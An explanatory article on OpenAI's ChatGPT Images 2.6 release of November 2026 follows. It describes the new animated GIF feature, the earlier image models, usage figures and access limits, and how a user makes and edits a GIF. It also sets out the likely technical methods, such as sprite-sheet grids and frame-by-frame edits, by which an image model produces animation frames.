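# ChatGPT Images 2.6 and its animated GIFs

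## What did OpenAI release on 4 November 2026?

OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, released the image-generation model ChatGPT Images 2.6 on 4 November 2026. Like the company's earlier image models, it makes and edits still pictures. It can also make animated GIFs, which are image files that show several pictures (frames) one after another in a short, silent loop.

The model arrived in three places at once, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026): in ChatGPT, in Codex, which is OpenAI's assistant for programmers, and in the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls OpenAI's models. The new features are these:

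- ChatGPT can make a GIF from a written description or an uploaded photo, and the user can then change the playback speed and edit single frames, as gen-ai.news' *ChatGPT can now turn text prompts and photos into animated GIFs* (2026) reported.
- A user can save a reference image, meaning a picture that shows the model what a subject or style should look like, instead of uploading it again for every edit.
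- Images come out 50% faster than before, by OpenAI's figure.
- Edits are more precise, also by OpenAI's account, and characters, products and brand details hold steadier from one round of changes to the next.
- OpenAI added export to SVG, a file format that stores a picture as shapes and curves, so that it can be enlarged without blur.
- Developers get new controls in the API and a choice of two models: GPT-Image-2.6 Flare, the faster one, and GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst, for detailed work.

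OpenAI's own examples of what the GIFs are for are commercial: a brand mascot that moves, a product photo that becomes a loop.

### Models, prompts, tokens and the API

An image model is a program that has learned, from a very large number of pictures and their descriptions, how words relate to the way things look. When someone gives it a request, called a prompt, it produces a new picture rather than searching for an existing one. A prompt is usually a few words of ordinary language, but it can also include pictures, such as a photo of a dog with the instruction to put the dog on a beach. *Creating images with ChatGPT* (2026), a beginners' guide from OpenAI, advises that one to three clear sentences are enough in most cases.

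Before a model processes a prompt, software splits the text into tokens, which are pieces about the size of a short word or part of a longer one. Pictures are also converted into tokens, and developers pay by the token. Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2* gave prices of $8 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens for the image model OpenAI released in April 2026. At that rate, a picture that took 1,000 tokens to produce would cost the developer three cents. People who use ChatGPT pay a monthly subscription or nothing, and have usage limits instead of per-token charges.

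A developer's program uses the API by sending a prompt to OpenAI's servers and getting an image file back. OpenAI's *Image generation*, a guide for developers, calls the two basic operations generations (a new picture from a text prompt) and edits (changes to an existing one). A furniture shop could use edits to show the same sofa in twenty different rooms, and its customers might not know that it had used OpenAI's API.

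"Images 2.6" is the name that ChatGPT users see, while developers choose between two models, Flare and Sunburst. The September generation, Images 2.5, had the same split and the same model names. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) described Flare as bringing the Images 2.5 improvements to the API and Sunburst as adding "an extra level of precision" but with longer waits. That suggests that the model inside ChatGPT is close to Flare, though OpenAI did not say they were the same model.

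### The models before it

Until March 2025, ChatGPT passed requests for pictures to DALL·E, a separate image generator. On 25 March 2025, OpenAI announced image generation within GPT-4o, the general-purpose model that then ran ChatGPT. According to an OpenAI post reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI's built-in image generator for ChatGPT is now available to free users*, people could describe a picture in the chat and specify its proportions, its exact colours or a transparent background. The feature went viral and reportedly brought ChatGPT millions of new users. In April 2025, developers got the same technology through the API under the name GPT-Image-1, according to Neowin.

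OpenAI released the next model on 16 December 2025, calling it GPT-Image-1.5 in the API and the new ChatGPT Images everywhere else. The main change was in editing. According to OpenAI's *新しい ChatGPT Images が登場* (2025), the Japanese edition of the launch post, the model altered the part of a picture that the user asked about and left the lighting, the composition and people's faces alone. It was also up to four times faster. Engadget's *ChatGPT image generation is now faster and better at following tweaks* pointed out that the speed mattered because people, particularly those without a paid plan, could wait quite a while for a picture at busy times.

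Images 2.0, which OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.0* (2026) dates to 21 April 2026, looks like the largest step since the first. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*, the model could plan a composition before drawing it, look things up on the web, and return up to eight matching images from a single prompt. A GIF is also a set of matching pictures, so this last ability matters for what came later. The model was also much better at writing inside pictures, including in Japanese, Hindi and Bengali. It could produce images up to 2,000 pixels wide, and up to three times as wide as they were tall, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0, Codex Labs developer training service* (2026). Within hours, the developer version, GPT-Image-2, led by 242 points in the text-to-image ranking of Image Arena, a leaderboard on which people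 vote between pairs of pictures from different models. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-image-2* called the lead unprecedented.

OpenAI then released Images 2.5 on 8 September 2026. Its main improvement was in keeping a person or pet recognisable, which had often been difficult for image generators. In early testing for Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026), the new model did this much better than the previous one. The release also included a way to draw a rough sketch for ChatGPT to finish, templates for posters and flyers, and comments that users could pin to a spot on the picture.

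OpenAI released Images 2.6 only eight weeks after the previous model. The gap between the first two models in the series was nearly nine months, and the next two gaps were each four months or slightly more. Judging by the feature list, 2.6 is a smaller change than 2.0 was.

### Four billion images a week

OpenAI gave usage figures with its last two releases, reporting that people were creating more than 3 billion images a week in September and 4 billion a week in November. The November figure is about 570 million a day, or 6,600 a second.

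Use probably grew over the two months, by anything from a few percent to a third. The figures are too round to give a more precise estimate, since "more than 3 billion" could mean 3.1 billion or 3.8 billion. The two counts may also cover slightly different things. OpenAI's September figure was for ChatGPT Images and the GPT-Image models in the API, while its November figure adds together ChatGPT, Codex and the API. Codex users could already make images in September, and OpenAI may or may not have counted those under ChatGPT.

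The total also combines different kinds of use. A retailer's program that generates ten thousand product pictures overnight adds as much to it as ten thousand people who each make one birthday card. The total doesn't show how many people use the feature, how many of the images are edits of earlier ones, or how many people kept. It also doesn't show how popular GIFs are, because OpenAI published it on the day it announced them. Future totals will be harder to interpret, since a GIF with twelve frames could reasonably count as one image or as twelve.

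### Who can use it, and how much

OpenAI seems to have released ChatGPT Images 2.6 to everyone with ChatGPT. Graham Barlow wrote in TechRadar's *ChatGPT Images 2.6 is here*, published the day after the launch, that the model was available at all subscription levels, including Free. He had already used it to animate a photo of his cat. The launch was much smoother than the one in March 2025, when OpenAI delayed the GPT-4o image generator for free accounts because of unexpected demand. Those users waited just over a week, Stuff (2025) reported.

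Images 2.5 ran in ChatGPT on the web, on desktop and on phones, and 2.6 presumably does too. *Images in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's help page for the feature, listed no excluded countries a few days before the launch. It said that parents may be able to switch off image creation for a teenager whose account is linked to theirs. It also said that "images with thinking", the mode in which the model reasons before it draws, was open only to the Plus, Pro and Business plans, with Enterprise and Edu (the plans for large organisations and for education) to follow. That limit dates from Images 2.0 and probably still applies, in which case free users get 2.6 without this mode.

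OpenAI also limits how many images free users can generate, but doesn't publish the number. The cap applies only to images, and text chats are unlimited apart from safeguards against abuse, according to the early November version of OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*. A user who reaches the cap sees a notice with a button for upgrading to Plus, and can either pay, which resets the count, or wait.

OpenAI used to be more specific about its free image limits. In August 2024, free users could make two images a day with DALL·E, as MacRumors' *ChatGPT Now Lets You Generate Two Images Per Day For Free* (2024) reported. On 27 March 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "our GPUs are melting" (GPUs are the chips that run the models) and that free accounts would soon get three images a day. The reviewer who quoted him in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT’s updated image generator is now free for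 all* made one image before having to wait. When Images 2.5 came out, OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT release notes* that existing limits were unchanged, but didn't say what they were.

The missing number matters more for GIFs because OpenAI's FAQ doesn't say how they count towards the allowance. If each frame counted as an image, a free user might use up a day's allowance on one GIF. The feature would be generous if a whole GIF counted as one image. OpenAI also announced no change in the first days after the launch. *Mga note ng pag-release*, the Filipino edition of its product release notes, covers a payment wallet and the retirement of older voice modes between 10 and 13 November, but doesn't mention images.

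### How much of it is new?

Barlow called the update "only a 0.1 upgrade" and found that not much had changed. He counted two new features, the GIFs and the saved reference image, while OpenAI's list is about three times as long. He thought the saved reference image might prove more useful than the GIFs in the long run.

OpenAI's list is longer than Barlow's mostly because it includes features for developers. The new API controls and the choice between Flare and Sunburst matter to them, but people who only make pictures in ChatGPT will never see either. The rest of OpenAI's list is mostly speed and precision, which OpenAI had advertised for Images 2.5 eight weeks before in almost the same words. The new claims may still be true, and a 50% gain in speed would be welcome to anyone on their tenth round of edits, but a reviewer could easily miss such incremental improvements on the first day.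 SVG export is the only item Barlow seems to have left out unfairly, though few people other than designers will miss it.

One of the two new features, the saved reference image, may not be entirely new. OpenAI's release notes for 1 October show that ChatGPT users who tried on clothes virtually could already save a photo of themselves for the next time, and the reference image in 2.6 looks like a broader version of the same idea. Animation has no such forerunner in the earlier releases. The closest feature, from the end of August, turned a photo into a pack of stickers for messaging apps.

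For people who use ChatGPT, Barlow is about right that Images 2.6 is a somewhat quicker Images 2.5 with a GIF maker. A company that generates thousands of product pictures would care most about the speed and the choice of models, and less about the GIFs.

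## How do people make and edit GIFs in ChatGPT?

To make a GIF in ChatGPT, a user includes the word "GIF" in a typed request, without having to open a menu or switch modes. In Mstimaj's *How to make a GIF in ChatGPT*, a short video lesson from 28 November 2026, a request for a gingerbread man dancing on a kitchen counter produces a still picture, and the same request with "GIF" added produces an animation of him dancing. Oberoi (2026), in *ChatGPT finally adds the image tool the internet has been waiting for*, reported that OpenAI was rolling out the feature on the web, desktop and phones.

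Making a GIF in ChatGPT used to take more work. *Creating Animated GIFs/WebPs Using ChatGPT*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, describes the older method, in which the user put the pictures in a folder, named them 0.png to 9.png, zipped the folder, uploaded it and asked ChatGPT to join the pictures into an animation. Just before the launch, ChatGPT could also return a GIF directly, but Oberoi didn't consider it truly animated because it only imitated movement with two slightly different frames.

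To illustrate the rest of the process, suppose someone has a photo of their terrier sitting on a doormat and wants a looping GIF of the dog waving.

### Writing the request

As soon as the user types "GIF", four buttons appear under the message box for setting the number of images, the style, the aspect ratio (the shape of the picture) and the subject. Mstimaj left all four alone and thought the result was fine, but recommends setting the aspect ratio, for example to portrait for a phone. That seems right, because the shape is awkward to change later. In the editor for still pictures, choosing a new aspect ratio makes ChatGPT generate the image again. If GIFs work the same way, a user could lose a good loop by asking for a wider one.

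A GIF can start from words alone, a photo or a sketch. TechRadar's Graham Barlow used a photo of his cat and a fairly simple Halloween-themed prompt. To sketch in the phone app, a user types @, selects Sketch, draws with a finger and adds written instructions, according to OpenAI's help page, which describes these steps for still pictures made with Images 2.5. Images 2.6 can also animate a hand-drawn character, such as an owl, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI запустила Images 2.6* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

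Photos are the hardest of the three to get right because people know what the subject should look like. The terrier's owner will notice at once if the dog has the wrong ears, but a gingerbread man's face can differ a little from what the user had in mind without anyone noticing.

"Make a GIF of my dog waving" might be enough of a prompt, but it leaves the model to fill in which paw moves, how far, and how the GIF ends. InternetUA describes the input as a written sequence of movements, so a fuller prompt might be "The dog lifts its right front paw, waves it twice and puts it down again. The camera and background stay still, and the last frame matches the first."

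### Checking the first result

While ChatGPT works, it shows a tile of small dots that light up blue and a counter that climbs towards 100. Mstimaj found that this usually took a couple of minutes. Users can do other things in ChatGPT while it makes a still picture, and the same may be true of GIFs.

ChatGPT's behavior during the wait varies. In one of Mstimaj's runs, it made a still picture first and then turned it into a loop, explaining each step. In another run on the same morning, it returned a finished GIF with no commentary. So a still picture that appears first doesn't necessarily mean ChatGPT has ignored the request for a GIF.

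The first thing to check in the finished GIF is whether the dog looks the same in every frame. According to gen-ai.news, OpenAI claims that Images 2.6 keeps a subject recognisable from frame to frame, well enough for flipbook-style animation. But a recognisable subject can still vary. If the terrier has a white patch over one eye, the patch could grow and shrink slightly while the dog remains obviously the same animal. This wouldn't matter in a single picture, but a short loop may repeat the flaw every second or two, making the patch seem to pulse.

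The second thing to check is how the loop restarts. If the GIF ends with the paw in the air and begins with it on the mat, the paw will snap down each time. The forum post describes a fix called a bounce, in which the user repeats some of the frames in reverse order. Three frames numbered 0, 1 and 2 normally play as 0, 1, 2, 0, with a jump from 2 back to 0. Adding a copy of frame 1 at the end gives 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, so the paw comes down the way it went up. Ten frames would become eighteen, since every frame except the first and the last appears twice.

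To make a GIF play forwards and then backwards, users of the old method had to copy and rename the files by hand. With Images 2.6, they can try asking ChatGPT for this effect in words. It suits a wave, a nod or a wagging tail, but a dog walking across a garden would walk backwards for half of the loop.

Text can also cause trouble. If the doormat has "WELCOME" printed on it, the model has to draw the same seven letters in every frame. Even when each frame is readable, small differences in letter shapes will make the word shimmer, and a single misspelt frame will look like a brief smudge. The owner can avoid the problem by asking for a plain mat. For a caption, it's probably safer to make the GIF without words and add them afterwards in another program.

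### Changing the speed and correcting a frame

The user can set the playback speed from half to twice the original, according to Oberoi. If the terrier's loop has twelve frames and shows each for a tenth of a second, it lasts 1.2 seconds at the original speed. At 0.5x it lasts 2.4 seconds and shows five frames a second, and at 2x it lasts 0.6 seconds and shows twenty.

The speed control presumably changes only how long each frame stays on the screen, without adding new frames. If so, slowing a loop will also make it jerkier, because at five frames a second a viewer can see separate pictures. Someone who wants a slow, smooth wave could ask for more frames, or for smaller movements between them, instead of lowering the speed.

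Accounts of the frame editing differ a little. gen-ai.news' *ChatGPT will now make you animated GIFs* (2026) describes users inspecting the animation frame by frame and calls the control modest. Oberoi wrote that users would be able to edit individual frames, and gen-ai.news' other article on the launch agrees. These accounts probably describe the same tool, in which the user steps through the frames and picks one to change. ChatGPT also keeps the options it already offered for still pictures, such as the edit box and the buttons for resizing the picture or removing something from it.

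Playing a GIF at half speed helps people find mistakes, even if the finished version will run faster. The terrier's owner might slow the loop down and see that the white patch disappears in the fourth frame. They could then choose that frame and ask ChatGPT to restore the patch to match the first frame, without changing anything else.

The correction could cause a new fault. OpenAI warns that when someone highlights part of a still picture to edit, the changes may spread beyond the highlighted area. If the doormat moves slightly in a single photo, the person editing it might never notice, but the same shift in the fourth frame of a GIF will make the mat twitch once in every loop. It's therefore worth replaying the whole loop after each correction and checking the background as well as the dog.

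Editing makes sense if only one frame is wrong, but if the patch changes in five of the twelve frames, the owner will probably do better to start again with a prompt that describes the patch, since each correction means another wait and another chance of a mismatch. Once the frames are right, the owner can set the final speed. A wave that looked fine in slow motion may seem sluggish at normal speed, and the owner might choose 2x to make the dog look more excited.

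### Saving, sharing and deleting

A download link appears under the GIF. Mstimaj says a GIF is easier to use than a video because it starts without a tap, repeats by itself and fits into a message, an email or a web page. People can also share the GIF without leaving the app, according to gen-ai.news.

For still pictures, the app has separate Copy, Save and Share buttons. Save is the safest choice for a GIF, since some programs paste a copied GIF as a still picture. On a phone, the user can also share the prompt as a link, through the Prompt template option, so that somebody else can make their own version. OpenAI may not have extended this option to GIFs.

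ChatGPT automatically saves the images people make with it in a section called Images. According to OpenAI's help page, the only way to delete an image is to delete the whole conversation in which ChatGPT made it. If the terrier's owner had ten failed attempts and one good GIF in the same conversation, they would have to download the good one before deleting the rest. For this reason, it may help to start a separate conversation when working with a private photo.

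### Saved reference images

After the wave, the owner may want more GIFs of the same dog asleep, barking, or wearing a birthday hat. Before Images 2.6, they could upload the original photo again for each request, which is tedious, or ask ChatGPT to change the last picture it had made. Changing the last picture is quicker, but the model then works from its own drawing, so a small error in the first GIF can carry over into the second and grow in the third. With a saved reference image, the model can use the original photo each time without a new upload.

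This is probably why Barlow thought the feature might stay useful longer than the GIFs. He called the reference image persistent and said it helps people who request many different edits. His wording suggests that the image also carries over from one conversation to the next.

People could already reuse old uploads through Library, ChatGPT's file store, which automatically keeps the files they upload in their chats, including pictures. OpenAI offers Library on the web to free and paying users, including those in Europe. The difference seems to be convenience, since a saved reference is ready to use, while a user has to find a photo in Library and attach it to the new request.

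Library also affects privacy, because ChatGPT may keep a photo there that the user never chose to save. Someone who uploads a picture of their child to make one GIF could have a copy in the conversation and another in Library. To remove the picture, they would need to check both.

OpenAI's general policy has been that it may train its models on what people put into ChatGPT from personal accounts, unless they turn this off in the settings, and that it doesn't train on business accounts by default. The same policy presumably covers saved reference images, so people who want to keep family photos out of training can check the setting before uploading them.

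OpenAI recommends on its training site, OpenAI Academy, that anyone making pictures of a real person, including a colleague, upload a reference photo for accuracy and make sure they have permission to use the person's likeness. A saved reference makes it easier to forget about permission, since the user may get it for one picture and then keep using the face for months. ChatGPT may remind teenagers before some uploads not to share sensitive personal information.

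### Which uses hold up?

OpenAI suggests using GIFs for brand mascots and product photos. InternetUA also lists reactions, memes and animated storyboards, which are rough moving drafts that help a film-maker plan a shot before producing the video.

Reactions and memes are the best-supported uses so far. Mstimaj made a GIF of Santa dancing in front of a fireplace from a single typed line, without any editing software, and Barlow's Halloween cat is the same kind of joke. Oberoi expects people to make sets of GIFs of themselves looking happy, angry or surprised. In *You can now generate and edit GIFs with ChatGPT*, Carson (2026) recommends the feature to people tired of the well-known GIF of Homer Simpson backing into a hedge. Small errors matter less in these uses because a reaction GIF appears in a group chat for a few seconds, and a slightly wrong paw may even make it funnier.

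Mascots are much more demanding, because a company's owl has to look the same in every GIF the company publishes. One good GIF of a dancing Santa doesn't show that ChatGPT can do this. A proper test would be to make perhaps twenty GIFs from one saved reference on different days and compare them side by side. Until someone does that, a company should expect to check every frame by hand.

Mstimaj suggests that readers try making a GIF of a slowly turning product for a shop listing. If the shop has uploaded only a photo of the front, the model has to invent the back, and customers could see a handle or label that the real product doesn't have. Steam rising from a mug or light passing over a watch would be a safer loop, because the product stays still and the shop can compare each frame with the original photo.

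Storyboards may turn out to be the best professional use, though neither Barlow nor Mstimaj tried one. A film-maker mainly needs to see who moves where and in what order, and will discard the GIF once the real shot exists, so it doesn't matter if a face changes slightly between frames.

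## How can an image model produce motion?

An image model can make an animation by drawing a few still pictures, each slightly different from the last. An ordinary program then joins them into a file that plays them in order, like a flipbook. The pictures must match in everything except the part that moves, which is difficult because two pictures from the same prompt normally differ in many small ways.

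OpenAI hasn't explained how Images 2.6 makes its frames. But developers had already tried several methods with the company's earlier models, and the new model's settings offer some clues.

### What a GIF file holds

CompuServe, an American online service, introduced the GIF in 1987, when connections were slow and most screens showed few colours. An animated GIF contains frames, a delay for each frame, and usually an instruction to loop, either a set number of times or forever.

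Each frame of a GIF has a palette, a list of at most 256 colours, and the file records every pixel as a number that points to a colour in the list. A cartoon owl needs far fewer than 256 colours, but a photo can need more, since an ordinary digital photo can use about 16.8 million. Suppose an evening sky fades from orange to dark blue over 1,000 rows of pixels, and only 20 palette colours are available for it. Each colour then covers about 50 rows, and the viewer sees stripes, an effect known as banding.

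The usual fix is dithering, which mixes pixels of two available colours so that they look like a third colour from a distance. This hides the stripes but adds grain, which can seem to move if its pattern changes between frames.

Dithering also makes the file larger. GIF compression is lossless, so it preserves every pixel exactly, and it saves space by replacing repeated runs of pixels with short codes. A flat blue background has many such runs, but dithered fur has few. JPEG, the usual format for photos, produces much smaller files by discarding detail that people barely notice. Before compression, a frame of 512 by 512 pixels takes up 262,144 bytes, one for each pixel, so nine frames take up about 2.4 million. A simple drawing might shrink to a small fraction of that, but a dithered photo could easily stay above a million bytes.

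A GIF can also save space by storing only the part of a frame that has changed. If a terrier waves its paw in front of a wall, the file needs to store the wall only once, as long as the wall is identical in every frame. An image model that redraws the wall each time may introduce differences too small to see, which the file then has to store as well.

OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* uses a monkey lifting a glowing paper lantern in a snowy forest at dusk as its worked example. This scene is hard to show in a GIF because the glow has to fade through many shades of amber and blue, and each frame can use only 256 colours.

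### How long does a loop last?

The GIF format stores each delay in two bytes, as a number of hundredths of a second. The largest number that fits is 65,535, which makes the longest possible delay nearly eleven minutes. According to OpenAI's *Create image*, a reference page for the API, the software rounds each delay to the nearest 10 milliseconds and caps it at the format's limit of 655,350 milliseconds.

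OpenAI's guide for developers gives a narrower range, from 20 to 2,000 milliseconds, with a default of 200. The lower limit makes sense because many browsers play frames with shorter delays much more slowly than the file specifies. Because GIF delays are set in whole hundredths of a second, a GIF can't run at exactly 24 frames a second, the usual speed of film, which would need 4.17 hundredths per frame. The closest it can get with equal delays is 25 frames a second.

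A loop of six frames at 0.2 seconds each lasts 1.2 seconds, or 0.6 seconds at double speed. By default, the API makes nine frames with a 0.2-second delay, which gives a loop of 1.8 seconds. Its maximum of sixteen frames lasts 3.2 seconds at the same delay. Ten seconds of video at 24 frames a second needs 240 frames, which is forty times as many as the six-frame loop and fifteen times the API's maximum.

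With so few frames, each one has to cover a lot of movement. The monkey in OpenAI's example lifts the lantern, looks up, blinks and lowers the lantern in nine frames, or about two per action. This makes the movement look jerky, which suits a cartoon better than footage of a real animal.

For a smooth loop, OpenAI recommends giving the subject a starting pose to return to and saying whether the camera should move. However, the last frame should show the subject one step short of that pose. If it copies the first frame, the pose stays on screen for two frames, or 0.4 seconds at the default delay, and the movement seems to pause. That could look natural in a wave, but a spinning wheel would appear to stick once per turn.

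### Why is it hard to keep the frames the same?

A prompt such as "a terrier on a doormat" leaves most of the picture open, including the length of the fur, the weave of the mat and the direction of the light. A model given the same prompt twice will fill in these details differently, and both pictures can be good. In a GIF, the second frame has to repeat nearly every detail of the first. The dog's markings, size and position have to match, and the light and background have to stay the same. If the dog is lifting a paw, the paw has to move in roughly even steps from frame to frame.

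The chance of a mistake also grows with the number of frames. Suppose a model gets each frame right 95% of the time, independently of the others. All six frames of a short loop would then be right about 74% of the time, and all sixteen frames of the longest GIF about 44%. For ten seconds of video, all 240 frames would be right about once in 220,000 attempts. So even a very good image model couldn't make a long, clean animation unless each frame depended on the others in some way.

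OpenAI warns in its developer guide that the models "may occasionally struggle to maintain visual consistency" when a character or brand element appears in several generations.

### One picture, cut into frames

The simplest way to keep the frames consistent is to ask for a single picture that contains all the poses, in a row or a grid, and then cut it into frames. Game developers call such a picture a sprite sheet. The poses tend to match because the parts of one image usually share a style and a light source.

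Codex used this method for its "pets", small animated characters on the user's desktop, months before OpenAI released Images 2.6. In *simonw/pedalican*, Willison (2026) describes asking for a pelican on a bicycle and saving every intermediate picture. GPT-Image-2 first drew a reference picture of the pelican. It then used that picture to draw four poses in a row on a bright magenta background, and software turned the row into a GIF of the pelican waving its wing.

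OpenAI's *hatch-pet*, the instructions Codex follows to make a pet, assigns the drawing to the image model and most of the remaining work to ordinary scripts. The scripts extract the frames, check each row and assemble the final sheet. They can also mirror a finished animation of the character running left, so the model doesn't have to draw the character running right. If the user supplies no picture of the character, *hatch-pet* has the model draw one from text and then use it as the reference for every row.

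The cutting takes more care than it might seem to. kazuph (2026), in *Codexのpetスキルでキャラがうまくジャンプできない問題を解決する*, a Japanese post about a pet that couldn't jump properly, went through the steps:

1. The script removes the magenta background, along with similar shades, because the model doesn't keep the colour perfectly even.
2. It looks for connected groups of the remaining pixels and treats the large groups as poses, in order from left to right.
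3. It attaches small loose pieces, such as a hand or a handlebar, to the nearest pose.
4. It places each pose in a cell of 192 by 208 pixels, using a common line for the feet.

The fourth step stops a walking character from bobbing up and down by accident. But if a script puts the feet on the line in every frame, a jumping character never leaves the ground, which may be what went wrong with kazuph's pet.

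A magenta background doesn't help if the GIF is supposed to show a real scene. The software then has to cut along the grid lines, so the model has to space its pictures exactly. If one picture sits five pixels too far to the right, the whole scene will jump five pixels when that frame appears. A grid of frames is a structured layout, and OpenAI lists precise placement in such layouts as another weakness of its image models.

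A model that can draw the same character eight times may still fail to draw a convincing walk. *Developing sprite sheets with gpt-image-2*, a discussion a developer started on OpenAI's developer forum, reports that full sheets often came out incomplete, with repeated poses. It also reports that GPT-Image-2 confused a character's left leg with the leg on the left of the screen. Seen from the side, the two halves of a step look almost the same except for which leg is in front, so if the model mixes up the legs, the character keeps repeating the same half-step.

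Another participant got better results with photographs. They requested an image of 1,536 by 1,024 pixels, divided into 24 pictures showing a scene at one-second intervals from a moving camera. The same person stayed recognisable throughout, though several faces had blotchy patches of noise. Each picture was only 256 pixels square, which left very few pixels for a face. In any grid, doubling the number of frames halves the number of pixels in each one, unless the whole image gets larger.

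### One frame after another

A developer can instead make the first frame at full size and then ask for changes, such as the same dog with its paw slightly higher. The developer can easily redo a bad frame before the next one depends on it.

The developer who started the forum discussion preferred making frames separately to making full sheets. This allowed a separate guide for every pose, a picture of a grey mannequin that the model had to redraw as the real character. Some frames still took several attempts because the model swapped the left and right limbs. Automatic checks didn't help much, since the model checking the pictures often made the same mistake. The finished frames also varied in style and size, so the developer put them together on one sheet and asked the model to even them out.

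The picture the model works from affects where errors show up. Suppose each new frame shifts the dog about two pixels left or right at random, relative to that picture. If each frame starts from the previous one, the errors add up. After eight steps, the dog will typically be almost six pixels from where it was in the first frame (two times the square root of eight), and it will jump back by that much whenever the loop restarts. If every frame starts from the original photo, the errors don't add up, but neighbouring frames will typically differ by almost three pixels, so the dog trembles throughout. Giving the model both the original photo for the dog's appearance and the previous frame for its position might reduce both problems.

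The same thing can happen to colours, markings and the shape of a face. OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* warns that repeated edits can change details the user wanted to keep. If every pixel in part of a picture must stay the same, OpenAI recommends pasting the approved change into the original instead of relying on the prompt.

That advice would work well for many GIFs. A program could keep the wall, the mat and most of the terrier from the first frame, and paste in only the new paw each time. The background then can't flicker, and the file is smaller because it stores the background only once. Makers of traditional cartoons similarly laid transparent sheets with moving characters over one painted background. The method fails when the camera moves, or when the paw casts a shadow outside the pasted area.

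### Several pictures from one request

The third method is to ask for several separate, full-size pictures in one request. Images 2.0 made sets of up to eight matching pictures this way, which built on each other, according to heise's *ChatGPT gets new image AI that thinks along and researches the web*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) attributes the ability to thinking mode.

This could work in two ways, and OpenAI's public descriptions would fit either. The image model might generate all eight pictures together, so that each affects the others as they form. Or a reasoning model might plan the series and then call the image model eight times, with the earlier pictures available as references. The second way is a better-organised version of making one frame after another.

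One developer compared all three approaches for a product called Pikumo, starting from a reference photo. The results in Pikumo's *gpt-5.4 thinking mode*, for eight pictures each time, were as follows:

| Method | Time | Size of each picture | Cost | Does the person stay the same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grid, cut into eight | 45 seconds | about 384 × 512 | $0.067 | Very well |
| Eight separate edits | about 5 minutes in turn, or 45 seconds in parallel | 1,024 × 1,024 | $0.54 | Varies from picture to picture |
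| Eight pictures in one response | about 11 minutes | 1,024 × 1,024 | about $0.59 | Best of the three |

The grid cost about an eighth as much as the other methods because Pikumo paid for one picture instead of eight. The third method took eleven minutes, or more than 80 seconds a picture, which suggests that the model made the pictures one at a time. The separate edits relied only on a written description in the prompt to keep the person's appearance steady, so they didn't test editing each frame from the one before.

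The last column is one developer's judgement, and it covers only the person's identity. That may be enough for a set of story panels, where the sofa can move from one panel to the next, but in a GIF the sofa also has to stay in exactly the same place.

The grid still seems the best method for GIFs. People mostly view them at a small size in a chat, where a frame of 384 by 512 pixels is large enough, and few would wait eleven minutes for a larger one. The full-size methods make more sense for a picture book or storyboard meant for print.

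### What has OpenAI disclosed about its method?

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (March 2025) describes GPT-4o's image generation as autoregressive, which means that the model builds a picture piece by piece, and each new piece depends on the ones before it. Chatbots write text the same way. The older generator, DALL·E, was a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and cleans up the whole picture over many steps.

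By April 2026 OpenAI had become more secretive. It called Images 2.0 a "generalist model" and declined to tell The Next Web whether it was autoregressive, a diffusion model or a mixture of the two. For Images 2.6, OpenAI has disclosed that Flare is the smaller model and Sunburst the base model, and that both can plan a picture before rendering it. Developers can set how much planning the models do. OpenAI has also explained that, for SVG export, the image model makes an ordinary picture and a second model uses it to write the SVG file, but its guide doesn't explain how GIFs are made.

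The limits in the guide suggest that the model may draw all the frames of a GIF as a grid in a single picture. The frames share one budget of pixels, and a developer who exceeds it has to ask for fewer or smaller frames. The default of nine frames would fill a three-by-three grid, and the maximum of sixteen would fill a four-by-four one. The monkey animation has nine frames of 512 by 512 pixels, which fit exactly into a square picture of 1,536 by 1,536.

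The monkey's frames are also so small that the model probably didn't draw them as nine separate pictures at that size. Each frame is 512 by 512, or 262,144 pixels, and the smallest still picture that Flare and Sunburst will make has 655,360. Nine frames on one canvas would be well above that minimum. The API also returns only the finished animation. If the model made the frames one at a time, the API could easily send each one as soon as it was ready.

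Images 2.6 most likely draws the frames as a grid in a single picture, which software then cuts up, but none of this evidence proves it. Developers can ask for any number of frames from two to sixteen, including seven or thirteen, which would leave empty cells in most practical grids. A model could also draw larger pictures and shrink them, and a shared budget might be OpenAI's way of limiting the computing power each request uses. The multi-picture feature of Images 2.0 is a less likely explanation, since it stopped at eight pictures and OpenAI reserved it for paying users, while free users can make GIFs.

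A developer could test this fairly easily, because the API reports how many tokens each request used. If a GIF with thirteen frames used as many output tokens as one with sixteen frames of the same size, the model would probably be filling a four-by-four grid and discarding three cells. The answer might soon change, though, because OpenAI still describes GIF output in the API as a preview.

If the model does draw a grid, the frames would influence each other under either design. A diffusion model would remove noise from all nine together. An autoregressive model would base the later parts of the canvas on the earlier ones, but it couldn't adjust the first frame to suit the last. Planning would therefore matter more, because before drawing most of the frames, the model would need to work out how the monkey returns to its starting pose.

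### How do video models differ?

A video model learns from footage, so it can pick up how things move as well as how they look. Clips of dogs show how fast a paw drops and how the ears swing when the head turns, while a photo of a dog with its paw in the air shows neither. An image model can still learn something about sequences from comic strips, sprite sheets and strips of film, and OpenAI may have trained its image models on video frames too. But nine drawings shown at equal intervals can convey little about timing, even if the model has learned it.

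Video models also typically generate all the frames of a clip together. While the model works on the paw in one frame, it can use the same area in the frames before and after, which helps to keep the movement smooth. Ten seconds of video at 1,280 by 720 pixels and 24 frames a second comes to about 221 million pixels, nearly 27 times as many as the largest still picture that Images 2.6 can make. Most video models handle this much data by working on a compressed version of the clip. Several neighbouring frames can share the same data in this version because very little changes in a twenty-fourth of a second.

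For short loops, the image model has some advantages. A video clip normally ends wherever the movement has got to, so a user who wants a loop has to force the last frame to match the first. In a grid, the first and last frames are on the same canvas, so the model can match them directly. A person can also inspect nine frames one by one and fix individual ones, as ChatGPT's GIF editor allows, while few people would do that with a 240-frame video.

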